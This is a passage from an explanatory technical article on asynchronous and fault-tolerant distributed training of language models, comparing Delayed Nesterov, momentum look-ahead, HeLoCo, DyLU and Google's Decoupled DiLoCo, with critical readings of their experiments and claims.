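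Later theory partly explains why averaging helps. In *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients*, Sharma, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) derived an exact condition for stable training with outer Nesterov momentum on simple quadratic losses. When the server's steps are small, the highest stable outer learning rate is roughly proportional to (1 − β)W, where W is the number of workers whose pseudo-gradients the server averages. By this rule, a server that feeds averages of four pseudo-gradients into its momentum, as DN does, can use four times the learning rate of one that feeds them in singly. However, the result assumes synchronous training with SGD on the workers, so it doesn't cover late updates.

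The 2024 study did not include a convergence proof. Satyen Kale and Arthur Douillard, who both worked on it, later co-wrote *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD*, which proves convergence for Local-SGD with Nesterov acceleration on the server. The proof applies to synchronous training with a convex loss and plain SGD on the workers.

Shi, Wang and Li (2026) gave a proof for asynchronous training with momentum in *Ordered Local Momentum for Asynchronous Distributed Learning under Arbitrary Delays*. It covers non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, and sets no limit on how late an update may be. Like DN, their method decays the server's momentum only once for every K arrivals, where K is the number of workers. But the workers also use momentum on their own steps and send it to the server, which gives a late contribution the weight it would have decayed to by then if it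 had arrived on time. The proof doesn't apply to DN, which gives every update in a group the same weight regardless of its age.

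## Later corrections and Decoupled DiLoCo: training on uneven machines in 2025 and 2026

Delayed Nesterov changes when the server updates its momentum, but the server still applies late pseudo-gradients unaltered. Starting in 2025, other groups tried to correct for the lateness. In 2026, Google's researchers instead returned to averaging several workers at once, in a system where no worker has to wait for the average.

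### Momentum look-ahead

The server's momentum shows roughly where the shared model is heading, so the server can send each worker a prediction of the future weights instead of the current ones. Ajanthan and colleagues, of the company Pluralis Research, built this into the server's rule in 2025:

m′ = βm + (1 − β)g

θ′ = θ − ε(βm′ + g)

Here θ is the predicted model, which the server sends to the workers. It is one momentum step, εβm, ahead of the underlying model. Ordinary Nesterov momentum also includes such a step, and the only new element is the factor 1 − β, which makes m a running average of past pseudo-gradients instead of a sum.

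With β = 0.9, this makes the momentum ten times smaller. If the workers keep returning the same g, m settles at g instead of 10g, so each arrival moves the model by 1.9εg, compared with 10εg on the naive server. Four arrivals then move it by 7.6εg, close to the 10εg of a synchronous round. This may be why look-ahead worked at DiLoCo's outer learning rate of 0.7, while the naive method needed 0.07.

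In the same steady case, the prediction lies only 0.9εg ahead, about half of one server update, although with four workers a pseudo-gradient is about three updates old when it arrives. Ajanthan and colleagues credit the method's success to the averaged momentum, which they consider a more reliable guide to the model's direction. Going by the arithmetic, weaker momentum may matter at least as much.

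Ajanthan and colleagues trained a model with about 90 million weights from scratch on Wikipedia text, using four workers and rounds of 50 steps. When the workers were uneven, a step took 0.30 to 1.70 seconds, depending on the worker. Look-ahead beat both naive asynchronous DiLoCo and Delayed Nesterov, with even and uneven workers, and roughly matched synchronous DiLoCo. With eight workers, it again beat the other asynchronous methods, but the naive method beat Delayed Nesterov for most of the run. They took the naive method's lead over Delayed Nesterov as a sign that frequent Nesterov updates help. A simpler explanation is that they left N at 4, although Delayed Nesterov needs N = 8 to reproduce a synchronous step with eight workers. At N = 4 the server takes two momentum steps for every eight arrivals, and at the same learning rate it moves the model about twice as far as a synchronous server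 would.

Pluralis Research's blog post *Efficient Asynchronous Low-Bandwidth Training on Heterogenous GPUs* describes look-ahead as better than every other method in every experiment, which overstates the comparison with synchronous DiLoCo. The post does acknowledge that every GPU must hold the whole model and that training over the internet would also require compressing the updates.

Shah and Sun reported the opposite ranking. With a model of 10 million weights and updates delayed by four rounds, look-ahead finished at a loss of 31.67 and Delayed Nesterov at 7.63. With no delay, look-ahead and ordinary Nesterov momentum had the same loss, 7.57. The rule above shrinks the momentum even when no update is delayed, so the two losses should have differed. Shah and Sun describe look-ahead as a projection whose length depends on the delay, and they probably tested that projection instead of the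 rule above.

### Correcting late updates by direction or age

Look-ahead treats all parts of a model alike. But a model's weights form many tensors, such as the weight matrix of one layer, and a late update may still be useful for some of them while working against others. In *HeLoCo*, researchers from Iowa State University, the Technical University of Darmstadt and two companies combined look-ahead with a check on each tensor. When a pseudo-gradient arrives, the server computes the cosine of the angle between each of its tensors and the corresponding tensor of the momentum. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.

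- At 0.2 or above, the server leaves the tensor unchanged.
- From 0 to 0.2, it turns the tensor towards the momentum and keeps its length.
- Below 0, it removes part of the component that points against the momentum.

The correction is stronger when the tensor is large compared with the momentum. Oddly, with the published settings, it changes tensors at right angles to the momentum much more than tensors that oppose it. If a tensor has the same length as the momentum and is at right angles to it, the server raises the cosine between them from 0 to 0.32. If the cosine is −0.5, the server removes only about 6% of the opposing component.

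The main experiment used a model with 15 million weights and five workers that took between 0.74 and 7.50 seconds per step. The fastest worker supplied 58.2% of the updates, with an average staleness of 0.72. The two slowest supplied 12% between them, with average staleness of 14.4 and 16.5. The final losses were:

| Workers' data | HeLoCo | Look-ahead | Naive, with Nesterov momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
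| Same mixture for all | 7.35 | 7.41 | 7.89 |
| A different language for each | 7.91 | 7.96 | 8.29 |

The HeLoCo team didn't test Delayed Nesterov, so these results can't show whether HeLoCo is better. The models had also learned very little. A loss of 7.35 is a perplexity of about 1,560, whereas the smallest model in the 2024 experiments finished with a perplexity near 41. A lead of 0.06 over look-ahead at that stage may not last with more training.

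In a longer series with 13 combinations of worker speeds, HeLoCo beat look-ahead in 12, by at most 3.3%. Synchronous DiLoCo learned more per step than HeLoCo in nine of the 13, but given equal time HeLoCo was ahead in all but one, which had one fast worker and four that were 15 times slower. When several workers were very slow, discarding their updates worked better than correcting them, though there is then little point in including those machines.

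Shah and Sun's own method, Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay, ignores an update's direction and shrinks it according to its age, down to zero at a cutoff, before passing it to Adam on the server. In a test on a model with 1 billion weights and a delay of eight rounds, it reached a loss of 7.20 after tuning, while DiLoCo's published settings ended at 241. Removing momentum from the DiLoCo server and lowering its learning rate achieved nearly all of that improvement, with a loss of 7.56. Shah and Sun also found Delayed Nesterov stable. On a model with 25 million weights, it had the lowest loss of the five methods they compared at delays of zero and four rounds, but not at longer delays.

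### The dispute over Dynamic Local Updates

The two groups disagree about DyLU, which gives slower workers fewer steps per round. Ajanthan and colleagues found that it improved every asynchronous method they tried, enough for all of them to beat synchronous DiLoCo. The *HeLoCo* team saw no consistent gain and left DyLU out of their later experiments. They suspected that it cut useful local training on the slow workers.

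The lengths of the rounds make this plausible. In Ajanthan and colleagues' test, the fastest worker took 50 steps per round, and DyLU's formula gives the slowest workers eight. In the HeLoCo test, a full round was only 20 steps and the slowest worker was ten times slower than the fastest, so the same formula gives it a single step. Its pseudo-gradient would then reflect only one batch of text, and most of the benefit of Local-SGD would be lost. DyLU probably works well only when a full round is long enough for the slowest workers to take several steps.

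Kim and colleagues found some evidence for DyLU in simulated training with 16 uneven workers in four regions. Adding DyLU to synchronous DiLoCo roughly halved the time to reach a given loss and reduced the text needed by about 11%. Their system, HALoS, uses both DyLU and Delayed Nesterov and adds a server in each region so workers don't have to wait for a distant one. It reached the target loss up to 2.1 times as fast as the 2024 method.

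### Decoupled DiLoCo

Arthur Douillard, Keith Rush, Yani Donchev and Zachary Charles led the development of Decoupled DiLoCo at Google, and the team presented it in April 2026. The team wanted to handle hardware failures as well as slow machines. In a run on a very large number of chips, some chip is nearly always broken, and in ordinary data-parallel training one broken chip can stop all the others.

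As *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes, the system splits the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at a time:

1. Each worker trains continuously. After every step it reports how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. The server takes the fragments in turn. For each one it waits until at least K workers have reported, and then a little longer in case others do. This extra wait is the grace window.
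3. It fetches the fragment from the workers that reported and merges their pseudo-gradients, giving more weight to workers that processed more tokens.
4. It takes a Nesterov step and sends the new fragment to all the workers. They overwrite their own copies and carry on.

A worker's weight in the merge is the number of tokens it processed multiplied by its tokens per step. A worker that takes half as many steps as another with the same batch size gets half the weight. If chip failures halve a worker's batch while it takes the same number of steps, its weight drops to a quarter.

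The grace window takes no time away from training, because workers keep training during the exchange. The team allows two training steps for the whole exchange. If a step takes 1 second, and the server needs 0.3 seconds to collect K reports and 0.5 seconds to exchange the data, 1.2 seconds are left. The server can use part of that for the window, and it adjusts the window's length as speeds and connections change. In the 2024 method, a worker that had finished its round sat idle during the grace period.

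The team also changed how the server averages pseudo-gradients. Those from different workers were nearly at right angles to one another, and averaging M such vectors gives a result √M times shorter than each of them. The server therefore averages their lengths and directions separately, so the result is as long as the average pseudo-gradient. The team wanted to avoid retuning the server for every number of workers, but the method should also keep the size of the steps steady when the number of workers varies between merges. With 16 workers, using the method for all parameters except the embedding (the table that turns tokens into vectors) raised the average text score from 52.7 to 54.5.

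No worker waits, but a worker that misses a merge loses some of its work. It still overwrites its copy of the fragment with the merged result, so its latest changes to that fragment never reach the shared model.

### A test on mixed chips

The team trained a model with 2 billion weights on 26 billion tokens, using four workers on each of two generations of Google's TPU chips. The slowest workers were 18% behind the fastest, and the team added a further 10% variation in speed. (The paper calls one of the two chips v5e in the text and v6e in a caption. The other is v5p. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a post on Google DeepMind's website, mentions v6e and v5p.)

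| Server's rule | Useful time | Text score | Vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight workers | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| K = 1, no grace window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| K = 1, with grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

The scores are averages over seven text and seven vision benchmarks. With K = 1 and no window, the server usually merged one worker at a time, which the team compared to the 2024 setting. This kept every chip busy but lowered the average scores by 3 points on text and nearly 12 on vision, and adding the window recovered the loss without making any worker wait.

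The result fits the 2024 diagnosis that many separate momentum steps do worse than one step with an average. But momentum may not be the only cause, because a server that updates after nearly every report also returns to each fragment sooner, so workers train for less time between exchanges. The team didn't try Delayed Nesterov, which might also have recovered some of the loss.

The small differences between waiting for every worker and using the window mean little. When the team changed only how they divided this model into fragments, text scores ranged from 54.4 to 55.4 and vision scores from 35.5 to 37.6. The scores for waiting match those of the paper's standard eight-worker run on every benchmark, so the team probably reused that run. Reusing it should be harmless, since speed doesn't affect what a fully synchronous method learns.

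A more serious limit is that Decoupled DiLoCo's workers ran at similar speeds, whereas HeLoCo's slowest worker took ten times as long per step as its fastest. Decoupled DiLoCo's grace window lasted at most about one training step, so a worker four times slower than the rest would probably miss most merges and lose much of its work.

### Stale gradients and stale weights

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* says its method differs from asynchronous SGD because it never requires an update with a stale gradient. But the paper acknowledges that workers recovering from a failure rejoin with stale weights and optimizer states.

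The two statements are compatible only if "stale gradient" has a narrow meaning. Suppose a worker received a fragment in version θ_old and trained it to θ_old − δ, while the server has moved on to θ_new. The 2024 server would apply δ, a direction found at the old weights. The Decoupled DiLoCo server compares the worker's fragment with its own latest version and gets

θ_new − (θ_old − δ) = δ + (θ_new − θ_old)

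The last term is zero when the worker has the latest version, so the pseudo-gradient is fresh. If the worker has missed an update, the term pulls the shared model back towards the old weights. The worker's lateness therefore still affects the model, although the server isn't applying an old gradient as such. Even a healthy worker trains with a mixture of model fragments that it received at different times.

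The system limits how late a worker can be. After a short interruption, a worker continues and catches up as new fragments arrive. After a long one, it copies the weights and optimizer state of a healthy worker, and the copying must finish within 24 server steps. Conditions were much harsher in Shah and Sun's runs, which delayed every update by several rounds and diverged with DiLoCo's usual momentum.

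The team tested the effect of failures on a model with 5 billion weights, trained on 1 trillion tokens. They simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, which meant a failure about every 26 seconds. With eight workers, Decoupled DiLoCo scored 69.8 on text both with and without failures, and its vision score fell from 58.8 without failures to 58.6 with them, so rejoining workers evidently did little harm.

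With these failures, Decoupled DiLoCo had 88% useful time, compared with 58% for data-parallel training that can continue on the remaining chips after a failure. Douillard's post instead compares it with the 27% for a data-parallel version that can't continue, which is a less fair comparison.

### Training across four regions

The team also trained a model with 12 billion weights on eight workers in four regions of the United States: three in the West, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. The connections between the regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training steps took about as long as when all the workers were in one data centre, because the workers could exchange each fragment within the time of a single step.

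Douillard reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods. The paper gives a range of more than 10 to 20 times and calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning data-parallel training over such distances would reserve far more network capacity. The result is still useful for the team's intended purpose of borrowing spare machines wherever they are.

They tested that case separately, with a model of 2 billion weights and a simulated daily cycle in which extra machines came and went. When the number of workers periodically rose from four to eight, Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 75% of the time it needed with four. Data-parallel training took 2% longer with the extra machines than without them, because it had to stop to send them the model and then exchange gradients over greater distances. The final text scores were 60.7 for Decoupled DiLoCo and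 60.1 for data-parallel training.
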